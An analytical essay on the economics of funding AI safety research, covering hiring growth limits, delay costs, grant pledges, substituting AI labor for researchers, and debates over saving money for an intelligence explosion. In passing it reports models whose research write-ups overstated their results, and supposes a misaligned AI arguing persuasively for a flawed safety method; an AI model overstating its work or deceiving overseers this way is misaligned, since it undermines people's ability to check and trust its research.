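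An online essay, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, uses this assumption but acknowledges that it is unrealistic. In its model, a funder decides once a decade how much capital to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. Under the best plan, annual spending never exceeds about 3 percent of capital if there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050, or 5 percent if there is a 50 percent chance within ten years.

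When a reader asked how the model would work if labor were the scarce resource, the essay's author tried a version in which the community had 1 percent of the labor it needed and could add 20 percent a year by recruiting. The best plan was to spend all labor on recruiting until 2050, then put about 30 percent of each decade's labor into research. Letting researchers keep working from one decade to the next, with 3 percent a year quitting or retiring, didn't change the plan for the first three decades, though the author wasn't sure this version was right. But a field that did no research for decades would struggle to recruit because, as a commenter on Ord's 2014 essay pointed out, interesting research attracts researchers.

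### One equation for money and one for people

Sempere's model has separate equations for money and members, but it has no deadline and no ceiling on growth. A smaller model can include both:

yearly change in K = rK + D − w(h) × N

yearly change in N = hN − qN, where h − q can't exceed g.

K is the funder's capital, r is the return on it, D is new donations, N is the number of researchers and g is the growth ceiling. Each year employers hire new researchers equal to a share h of the current workforce, and a share q of the workforce leaves. Average pay, w(h), rises with h because employers who need many people quickly have to offer more. If 10 percent of researchers leave each year, a field that grows by 40 percent a year has to hire half as many people as it already has.

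If K doubles overnight, N stays the same. The funder can afford a higher h from then on, but only up to the ceiling.

### What one more researcher is worth

Because of the ceiling, a dollar and a trained researcher have separate values. Suppose the field is growing as fast as it can, with T years left. One more trained researcher today then adds

(e^(gT) − 1) / g

researcher-years before the deadline. With g at 0.4 and three years left, that is 5.8. If a tenth of researchers leave each year, this person can expect to work about 2.6 of the three years. The other 3.2 researcher-years come from recruits whom the field can absorb because it has one more person to absorb them.

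Suppose the funder values a researcher-year at $900,000 and pays $300,000 for it, a gain of $600,000. The table shows the most the funder should pay, on top of salaries, to have one more trained researcher today, ignoring interest.

| Time left | Researcher-years added | Value of one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.8 | $3.5 million |
| 2 years | 3.1 | $1.8 million |
| 1 year | 1.2 | $740,000 |
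| 6 months | 0.55 | $330,000 |

A dollar loses much less of its value over the same period. At a 10 percent return, a dollar held with three years left grows to $1.33 by the deadline, and one held with six months left grows to $1.05. The funder can still give that money to another cause afterwards. A researcher's value for this purpose falls by about 90 percent, so the ratio of a researcher's value to a dollar's drops steeply. If the funder were short of money instead of people, the ratio would be lower from the start, because the funder might not be able to pay the extra researcher.

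Sempere's equations also give money and members separate values, which economists call shadow prices. With the numbers in the 2020 simulation, one more member is worth $25,000. That is the present value of a $2,000 yearly donation that grows by 3 percent a year, given a 5 percent chance each year that the member leaves and a 6 percent return on capital. The figure rises by 3 percent a year forever, because no deadline ends the donations. The best amount to spend on recruitment doesn't depend on how many members there already are. It would if the model had a growth ceiling, since a larger workforce can absorb more recruits.

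### The cost of a one-year delay

A field has 1,000 researchers and three years left. It can grow at a continuous rate of 40 percent, which compounds to 49 percent over a year. If it starts now, the total labor is

1,000 × (e^1.2 − 1) / 0.4 = 5,800 researcher-years.

If it stays at 1,000 for a year and then grows at the same rate, the total is

1,000 + 1,000 × (e^0.8 − 1) / 0.4 = 4,060 researcher-years.

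| Year | Researcher-years, starting now | Researcher-years, waiting a year | Pay left unspent by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,230 | 1,000 | $69 million |
| 2 | 1,830 | 1,230 | $181 million |
| 3 | 2,740 | 1,830 | $271 million |
| Total | 5,800 | 4,060 | about $520 million |

The delay reduces total researcher-years by 1,740, or 30 percent, and more than half of the loss comes in the third year. With the delay, the field is smaller throughout and ends with about 2,230 researchers instead of 3,320.

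Even if hiring starts now, most of the spending comes later. Payroll is $369 million in the first year, $550 million in the second and $821 million in the third. The final year accounts for almost half of the total, but that spending depends on hiring that began in the first.

A 40 percent rate is optimistic, since the technical workforce recently grew by about 26 percent a year. At 26 percent, the totals would be 4,330 and 3,540, so the delay would reduce the labor by 18 percent. But funders had much less money during that period, so the workforce may have been growing well below its maximum rate.

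### What the unspent money could still buy

Suppose the funder regrets the delay and wants to recover the lost researcher-years. At a 10 percent return, the unspent $520 million could grow to at most about $580 million by the deadline, because most of it isn't saved until the third year. Adding the $920 million that the delayed plan already costs in its last two years gives the funder $1.5 billion.

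To catch up completely, the field would have to grow at a continuous rate of 78 percent a year for two years, more than doubling each year. With 10 percent of researchers leaving each year, it would have to hire at an annual rate of 88 percent of its size instead of 50 percent. The $1.5 billion would cover 4,800 researcher-years at about $312,000 each, so the funder could raise pay by only 4 percent to speed up hiring this much.

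The funder could instead try to recover part of the loss by raising everyone's pay. Suppose, generously, that organizations could absorb anyone the higher pay attracted. If the elasticity of labor supply is 0.5, the funder does best by paying about $416,000, which gains 540 researcher-years, less than a third of what it lost. If the elasticity is 2, it does best by paying $353,000, which gains 1,180, about two-thirds of the loss. Over two years, the lower elasticity seems more realistic for senior researchers, and Cook and Corlouer expected even less from money spent at the last minute.

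A richer funder could spend more than $1.5 billion and recover more of the loss, as long as organizations could still absorb the recruits. It could also spend the money on something other than people, such as AI systems that do research.

### Lead time

The time a field needs to reach a given size is

lead time = ln(target / current) / growth rate.

A field growing at 40 percent a year needs ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5 years, to grow fourfold. At the recent rate of 26 percent a year, it needs six years. If it has only three years left, it can't grow fourfold at either rate, whatever its budget.

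The formula gives the date on which the last recruits arrive. If they need six months to become productive and the funder wants a full year of work from the larger field, it has to begin five years before the deadline. In practice it has to begin even earlier, because it also needs time to investigate and pay its first grants.

### The argument for hiring early

The case for growing now, even if the funder would rather keep its money invested, depends on five premises:

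1. A field can grow only so fast without its work getting worse.
2. Most people hired this year will stay, and they will help to absorb next year's recruits.
3. Research that comes after the deadline is worth much less than research that comes before it.
4. Funders have enough money to keep paying the people they hire.
5. What new researchers do or learn in their first years will still be useful later.

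Coefficient Giving prefers money today to money in two years because of the first premise, that organizations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". In the example, waiting two years to start would yield 3,230 researcher-years, 44 percent fewer than starting now. Coefficient Giving offers no measurement of its own, but its view fits Penrose's theory of how firms grow.

The field also appears to have the money. The first-year payroll of $369 million is well under half of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026, though those commitments also pay for other things and for later years.

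Early research may also be worth more for a reason unrelated to hiring. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among safety research, research that makes its systems more capable, and customers during 18 months of rapid progress. Safety knowledge reduces the danger from then on, so gaining it earlier protects more of the period. The best plan generally gives safety a larger share relative to customers at the beginning than later, unless safety research quickly becomes more productive. Unlike new researchers, computing power needs no training, so the model can't show how early to hire, but the same reasoning applies to any research whose results remain useful.

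### Reasons to wait

High investment returns make early hiring cheaper because most of the payroll in the example comes due late, though they may still favor waiting for a funder that can't yet afford to expand. To pay for the whole plan, a funder needs $1.48 billion today at a 10 percent return, but $900 million at 50 percent. Cook and Corlouer's results are consistent with this. They assumed that the money committed to AI safety was growing by 20 percent a year, slowing to 8.5 percent, and the best spending rate fell when they assumed slower growth. Presumably a funder that expects to be rich later can afford to spend more of what it has now.

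Better information is a stronger reason for delay. Ord calls our poor view of distant problems "nearsightedness". He thought that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, because the earlier work could easily address the wrong risk or solve a problem that someone else would have solved anyway. But he thought the same hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. Nearsightedness matters less for general-purpose resources, such as influence and new advocates, because people can redirect them.

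The worked example separates these two effects. Even if all the field's research in its first year turns out to be worthless, starting now yields 4,570 useful researcher-years in the following two years, compared with 3,060 after a delay, because of the first year's hiring. Ord was also thinking about dangers 25 to 35 years away, and it should be easier to see which research will matter three years ahead.

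Early recruits may also specialize in something the field turns out not to need. Suppose a third of those who join in the first year do so and contribute nothing afterwards. The field then begins its second year with about 1,330 useful researchers instead of 1,490, still a third more than if it had waited. This estimate overstates the benefit of early hiring if these recruits take up supervisors' time or recruit others like themselves. Specializing in the wrong thing is a real risk in 2026, because employers interviewed by MATS expected AI to take over much routine experimental work within two years. A funder could limit this risk by first hiring people with broad skills, along with the managers and supervisors that any research direction would need.

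Ord also warned that a movement that grows as fast as it can may change its values or become more likely to collapse. At the time, he still recommended putting more effort into growth for a decade. In January 2026, readers of the essay discussed whether the community had done enough of this. One thought it should have put more into growth and less into research, because it was still short of the talent that big problems demand. This is hard to judge because nobody can see how the field would look today with less research and more recruits.

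Hiring people and then running out of money to pay them does more damage than wasting the first year. In the example, the field's annual cost nearly triples between the first year and the deadline, when it reaches almost $1 billion. If the money stops in the second year, researchers lose their jobs just after leaving other careers, as some did when FTX collapsed. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* thought the effective altruism community had relied too heavily on FTX's money. The commenter wrote that fraud on that scale was unusual, but that young, fast-growing, unprofitable companies often fail. Anthropic's listing makes its founders' wealth easier to value, but the share price can still change. Funders should therefore hire only as many people as they can pay with money they already have, and treat pledged shares as a possible addition.

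Timaeus is an encouraging example of early funding. It raised about $600,000 in 2023, according to *When you donate can matter more than where*. By the time Coefficient Giving funded Resolution in 2026, part of Resolution's founding team had worked together at Timaeus for years, gaining experience that money could not have provided immediately.

### Committing now and paying later

A funder can promise money long before it pays. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year and wants to grow. The funder pledges $60 million, paying $12 million now, $20 million in a year and $28 million in two years. The director can then sign long contracts, rent a bigger office and hire a manager months before hiring the researchers who will need one. With a one-year grant, the director would have to tell candidates that their second year depended on a renewal.

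The funder can still invest the pledged money. At a 10 percent return, $53.3 million set aside today covers all three payments. But a pledge backed by risky assets may fail when the nonprofit most needs it. The last payment requires about $23 million today, and if that money is in AI companies whose shares fall by 80 percent, less than $5 million remains. With safe investments at 4 percent, the whole pledge requires $57.1 million, and the extra $3.8 million is a low price for a promise that employees can rely on.

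Coefficient Giving's recent grants to Redwood and Epoch AI last two and three years respectively. That helps, but an organization growing 40 percent a year only roughly doubles in two years, so one that wants to grow fourfold would need its next grant well before it finished expanding. A five-year pledge that shrinks toward the end would be better, since it would still pay some salaries if the funder changed its mind. The funder can make part of the pledge depend on successful hiring, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution, so that money for unfilled posts can go elsewhere.

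Reserves protect people if a pledge fails. Six months of pay for the 3,320 researchers at the end of the example would cost about $500 million. That is almost as much as the one-year delay would have left unspent, but the funder can hold a reserve while the field keeps hiring.

A drawback of long pledges is that a funder that has promised its money for five years can't move it when it learns something new. The funder can keep some flexibility by pledging to an organization instead of a particular project, if it trusts the organization's leaders to change direction.

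### One, three or ten years

The table compares starting now with waiting a year, for a field of 1,000 that grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent until it reaches 4,000.

| Deadline | Starting now | Waiting a year | Share of labor lost | Latest start for fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,230 researcher-years | 1,000 | 19% | Already too late |
| 3 years | 5,800 | 4,060 | 30% | Already too late |
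| 10 years | 33,600 | 30,600 | 9% | 6.5 years from now |

With one year left, the gain from hiring nearly disappears if recruits need training. If each spends six months learning before contributing anything, the additional people provide about 54 useful researcher-years instead of 230. Teaching about 490 of them also takes 38 researcher-years of their colleagues' time, at four weeks per recruit. The funder would do better to hire the few people who already know the work, or to give existing researchers more computing power and assistance.

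People disagree about how close the deadline has to be before training stops being worthwhile. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. But abergal, who works on such grants at Coefficient Giving, has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and thinks short deadlines mainly weaken the case for working with much younger people, such as high school students. The successful newcomers a grantmaker remembers are probably faster than average. Still, if six months of training is typical, a three-year deadline leaves enough time. With that deadline, the totals in the example fall to about 4,800 researcher-years without waiting and 3,560 with waiting, so waiting still loses a quarter of the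 labor.

Three years is too short to train many new supervisors, however, since in the mentoring model a junior needs about that long to become senior. The field would have to bring in experienced people from elsewhere to do most of the supervising. A three-year horizon also removes an advantage that young recruits have in ordinary science. In Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen argue that funders should prefer younger scientists to equally good older ones because the young have more years to use what they learn, but here both groups would have only three.

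A ten-year deadline restores that advantage and gives the funder time to grow the field gradually, which costs less. At a continuous growth rate of 20 percent a year, the field would reach 4,000 in about seven years, leaving three years to work at full size. The funder could also take a year to study which specialties it needs. The delay would lose at most 9 percent of the field's labor, and better choices might well make up for that loss.

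Nobody knows which deadline applies, but planning for one that is too late is the harder mistake to correct. A funder that prepares for three years and turns out to have ten has paid some salaries earlier than necessary, but it still has most of the people it trained. If it prepares for ten years and has only three, it probably can't afford to make up the lost time. Coefficient Giving has a team for short timelines, and its other AI teams hedge across different dates. For hiring, a similar split would mean recruiting experienced people for urgent work immediately and training juniors at a pace the funder could sustain for a decade.

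## Buying AI labor instead of hiring people

A funder that can't find enough researchers may be able to buy AI labor, which is research work that AI systems do and that the funder pays for as computing power. AI labor needs no recruitment and no years of training, and buying more of it doesn't mean raising the pay of everyone already in the field. If the computing power that does one researcher-year of work costs p dollars, then spending S buys

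AI labor = S / p.

The next unit costs p again, while the next human researcher costs more than the last.

In the earlier three-year example, the field that waited a year to start hiring lost 1,740 researcher-years and had up to $580 million left over. If AI labor could do everything a researcher does, and the equivalent of one researcher-year cost less than about $333,000, the full $580 million would replace all the lost work. If AI systems can only help existing researchers, the money buys much less research.

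### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing power can replace people. When computing power gets 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, an employer that keeps its costs as low as possible raises its ratio of computing power to people by σ percent. Economists often use a formula in which σ is constant:

Y = [a × H^k + (1 − a) × C^k]^(1/k), where k = (σ − 1)/σ.

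Y is research output, H is human labor, C is AI labor, and a is the weight on human labor. Suppose H, C and Y all start at 1 and a is 0.5. The table shows output as AI labor grows and human labor stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the AI labor | Output with 100 times | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
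| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Strict complements | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hiring limits stop mattering if AI labor and human researchers are perfect substitutes, because a funder can replace any missing researcher with computing power. But if they are strict complements, every unit of AI labor needs a person to direct it, so buying more than people can direct achieves nothing.

Output has a ceiling only when σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor, is below 1. At 0.7, unlimited AI labor raises the output of a fixed number of researchers only fivefold, and raising it further requires more people. Doubling the number of researchers would then double output, so each additional researcher would be worth far more to a funder than before AI labor became cheap.

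### Estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted the constant-elasticity formula in two ways. The estimate of σ is above 1 in the baseline version and below 1 in the "frontier experiments" version.

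The baseline version counts all the computing power a company uses for research, while the other version adjusts for the growing size of the best models. If a company gets 100 times as much computing power but a leading model also needs 100 times as much, the company can't run any more full-scale experiments than before. Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

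*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, an online essay, notes that people who debate this question have generally expected a σ below 1, so the baseline result is the surprising one. Epoch AI used an illustrative value of 0.7, taken from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of labor and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, in a passage that appears in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for a value closer to 1. Current estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1.

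The estimates also rest on only four companies, some of which were hiring very quickly. If those companies bought computing power partly because they couldn't hire faster, their wages understate what another researcher cost them. That could make computing power look like a better substitute for people than it is.

A more serious problem for a safety funder is that Whitfill and Wu group human and AI thinking together and compare it with the computing power that experiments need. They ask whether an AI company with unlimited thinking would run short of chips. A safety funder with a large surplus can pay for both experiments and AI labor, and wants to know whether it would run short of people with good judgment. Nobody has estimated σ between human judgment and those two inputs.

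Brookings' *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* applies the same kind of formula to the whole economy. It treats intelligence and physical capabilities as complements, so the benefit of additional AI levels off however fast AI grows. This limit matters less for AI safety research, because most of it happens on computers.

### How well AI systems do research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

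Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

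These are small tests, and models improve within months. AI systems have also proved famous open conjectures in mathematics this year, which suggests they can do more than routine work. But a computer can check a proof line by line, while funders have no comparable way to check whether a safety experiment addressed the right question, or whether a model that behaved well in a test will behave well elsewhere. The same AI system could therefore replace most of the labor in one branch of safety research and very little in another.

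Employers see a similar difference among their own staff. In interviews MATS conducted in late 2025, they reported that AI agents could implement entire software features, but that senior engineers got much more out of them than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. The agents have improved since, but these reports suggest that AI labor replaces juniors and complements seniors, so a single σ for "people" leaves out the most important difference.

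AI labor also has something like a mentor ratio, because senior researchers have to direct and check the AI systems. Suppose a senior researcher can spend 18 hours a week on this. If each AI-run project needs six hours, they can oversee three projects, however cheap computing power becomes. If better tools cut that to one hour, they can oversee 18. Overstated write-ups make checking harder, because the researcher has to look at the experiment instead of trusting the summary.

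Employers who use AI systems in place of juniors also train fewer future seniors. In the earlier model of mentoring, a field's senior group grows 40 percent a year if each senior trains three juniors, but only about 7 percent if each trains one and gives the rest of the work to AI systems. This slower growth hardly matters if AI will surpass the seniors in three years, but over ten years it could leave the field without enough people to direct the AI labor it can afford.

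### Paying for inference

Stein-Perlman thought almost $100 billion might be available for AI safety, and he proposed one way to spend much of it. Donors could buy inference (pay to run trained models) and have the models do safety work during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up AI research so much that they improve very rapidly. He thought this might absorb nearly unlimited amounts, but he was very unsure whether donors could spend even $10 billion that way effectively.

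His idea depends partly on whether a model's answer keeps improving when a buyer gives it more computing power. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes two cases. Suppose a company trains a model on tasks that let it write at most 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. In the first case, letting it write a million doesn't improve the answer, and Tillman thinks the earliest reasoning models were like this. In the second, which he calls compute extrapolation, the answer keeps improving as the model reasons for much longer than it did in training. He believes AI companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains.

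If money can only buy more copies of a model, a rich funder can't make any copy think more effectively about a hard problem. If more spending can improve a single answer, the funder can expect a better one for $1 million than for $1,000. Tillman expects this second kind of scaling to go furthest in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize small steps forward. Large inference budgets would therefore be more useful for trying to prove that a method is safe, or for finding flaws in security software, than for choosing a research agenda.

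Even if AI were a perfect substitute for human researchers, a funder would get diminishing returns from buying more of it. If the pace of research grows with the square root of labor, 100 times as much AI labor speeds research up only tenfold.

### Saving money for an intelligence explosion

In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and Davidson discuss early research suggesting that large donors should wait and spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. They think a donor who takes advanced AI seriously should expect investments to grow enormously, plausibly by 10 to 100 times. They also expect that once AI systems can fully replace human workers, hiring will no longer limit organizations' growth as it does today.

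A $300,000 salary pays for one researcher-year now. If the same money were invested and grew tenfold, it would become $3 million. That would buy the equivalent of ten researcher-years if AI labor were a perfect substitute for researchers and cost $300,000 per researcher-year. It would buy nothing useful if the two were strict complements and no researchers were free to direct the AI labor. The case for saving therefore needs both high returns and a high elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI labor and researchers.

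The returns are doubtful. One reader remarked that anyone who could reliably earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. MacAskill and Davidson also consider other objections, including that new donors may crowd out old ones, that heavy spending may attract grifters, and that a donor's values may change during a long wait. To guard against that change in values, they discuss giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

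Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* responds to both the podcast and an unpublished draft by MacAskill. Manifund says the draft suggests that a large donor might give away 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be more like 30 to 50 percent.

Part of Manifund's argument concerns other donors, many of whom already own stock in AI companies. In its simple model, a donation does good in proportion to its share of all philanthropic funding. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half the total. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, the other donors' stock will have grown tenfold too, and $10 billion could be 1 percent of total funding of $1 trillion a year.

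That example assumes that donors with $100 billion a year to give are waiting until they can sell their shares. This looks too high, since Anthropic's founders have pledged only about $150 billion in total. But the argument also holds for a much lower figure. If $7.5 billion a year is waiting and grows tenfold, the donor's $10 billion is still only 12 percent of the total, compared with half today.

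The weakness is the rule that only shares count, which implies that $85 billion a year does no more good than $2 billion. MacAskill, by contrast, expects AI labor to make large budgets far more useful than they are now. With the lower figure, waiting would be worthwhile if AI made each dollar more than about four times as productive. That gain is plausible only if AI systems can replace researchers, so the argument about other donors also depends on σ.

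Manifund's stronger argument is that some things take time however much money a donor has. A new organization has to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and gain legitimacy with outsiders. Funders learn by making grants and later checking which ones worked. MacAskill has a similar worry about his own proposal, which might fail if giving money well at a large scale requires learning lessons from the real world one after another. AI systems can quickly analyze the results of a two-year grant, but funders still have to wait two years for those results.

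The two sides agree on more than a reader would expect from their percentages. MacAskill favors funding the good opportunities available now, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks money today will often be best spent on helping donors give faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary grants do much the same thing, because they create organizations that can use more money later. For example, experienced safety researchers hired now produce research right away and could direct AI labor later.

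### How much people could absorb before 2030

The 5 percent and 30 to 50 percent figures aren't based on calculations of how much money safety research can use. Safety nonprofits spend about $1 billion a year. If that grew at a continuous rate of 40 percent, the optimistic rate from the earlier example, they could use roughly $5.8 billion in total over three years.

That is about 6 percent of Stein-Perlman's $100 billion, or 15 percent of the $40 billion in a more cautious estimate. Even if the new donors paid for everything, hiring people alone couldn't absorb 30 percent of either amount unless the field grew faster or each researcher cost much more. MacAskill's 5 percent is close to what a growing field could use, though he arrived at it in a different way.

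Manifund suggests that donors look beyond safety research and spend heavily on politics, citing the $20 billion it expects people to spend on the 2026 US election. It also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting program, which distributed $2 million in 2025. The program couldn't be sure of choosing grants as well as before if it expanded fiftyfold at once, which shows how hard it is to spend a large sum well.

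Stein-Perlman is the most enthusiastic of these writers about buying inference for safety work, but he doesn't recommend saving up for it. He thinks donors who expect much more funding to arrive should spend more now, because money they spend later would compete with everyone else's.

### What the money is for

Zvi Mowshowitz rejected MacAskill's proposal outright. He argued that money will matter far less after an intelligence explosion begins, because by then people will either have lost control of AI or be doing well, with plenty of funding and few chances left to change the outcome. He also objected that investing in AI companies may bring the danger sooner.

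Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's reply on a discussion forum, thought the disagreement came from different goals. MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, some futures are far better than others, and that steering toward the best ones is worth more than reducing the risk of extinction. A donor with that aim may see more clearly what to do once the explosion is under way. But a donor who wants to prevent a loss of control needs results before the most dangerous systems exist, so much of the money they saved could come too late.

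Manifund also finds it strange to wait until AI is much better and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, since that resembles letting AI take over. This objection is strongest for work that people can't check. An AI system with aims its makers didn't intend might produce a flawed safety method and argue for it persuasively. Its motives matter less if it produces a formal proof, provided people have correctly stated what needs proving.

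### A lab that buys safety with computing power

Some recent models treat computing power as the input to safety research. The lab in Gan's model starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for research that makes its systems more capable, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, so if safety's share stays at 5 percent, the computing power for safety grows eightfold over the 18 months of rapid progress, even if the lab hires no one.

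The lab can give safety research a larger share of its computing power by providing less to customers. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. That cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger was lower. The scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results illustrate the model and don't predict what computing power would achieve.

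In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan sets out how the lab learns. In simplified form,

monthly growth in safety knowledge = productivity × y(s).

Here s is safety's share of the lab's computing power, and y rises with s. The equation has no term for people, but s can't exceed 1, which limits how fast the lab can learn. At the productivity Gan uses, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months to halve the danger from a given model. Before regulators would accept the most capable model, the lab would have to cut its danger by a factor of 57, which would take about 17 months at that rate. So even a lab that could buy all its research labor instantly would have to start early.

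Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. That productivity presumably depends on how many people do the research, which Gan doesn't model separately. If senior researchers have to direct the work, raising safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 50 percent without adding senior researchers would reduce productivity, and y(s) would rise more slowly than Gan assumes.

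The model is also a poor guide for an outside donor who buys computing power in the hope that the amount matters. In the model, knowledge depends on safety's share of computing power and not on the amount, so doubling the lab's chips while keeping the shares the same wouldn't speed up safety research.

### Getting the models and the computing power

A donor with $10 billion and a good plan for using AI labor would still need a company willing to sell that labor. The leading AI companies have stronger models than any they have released, and they may keep the strongest for themselves, for safety reasons or because their own researchers want to use them. Outside groups can sometimes get special access, but they may need expensive security first, as Resolution expects.

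Computing power could be just as hard to get. Gan cites Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company says that a single pool of computing power serves its research, customers and internal needs, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. During an intelligence explosion, each hour of computing power would do more valuable research, so companies would be least willing to sell it just when safety donors wanted to buy it.

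Donors who own AI shares have some protection against a rise in the price of computing power, since their shares would probably rise too. But if a donor's shares and the price both rise tenfold, the donor can buy only as much computing power as before. Saving would then help only if better models did more with each unit of computing power and the donor could use those models.

A donor could instead reserve capacity years ahead. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. A contract with an outside funder would need to specify a quantity and a date, and guarantee access to both the chips and the newest models, because chips with only an old model are worth much less.

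Safety researchers could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without a company's permission. The best of these models are some months behind the leading ones. That lag is tolerable in ordinary times, but a six-month lag would be a third of the 18-month period in Gan's scenario, and researchers would be using older systems to study the dangers of newer ones.
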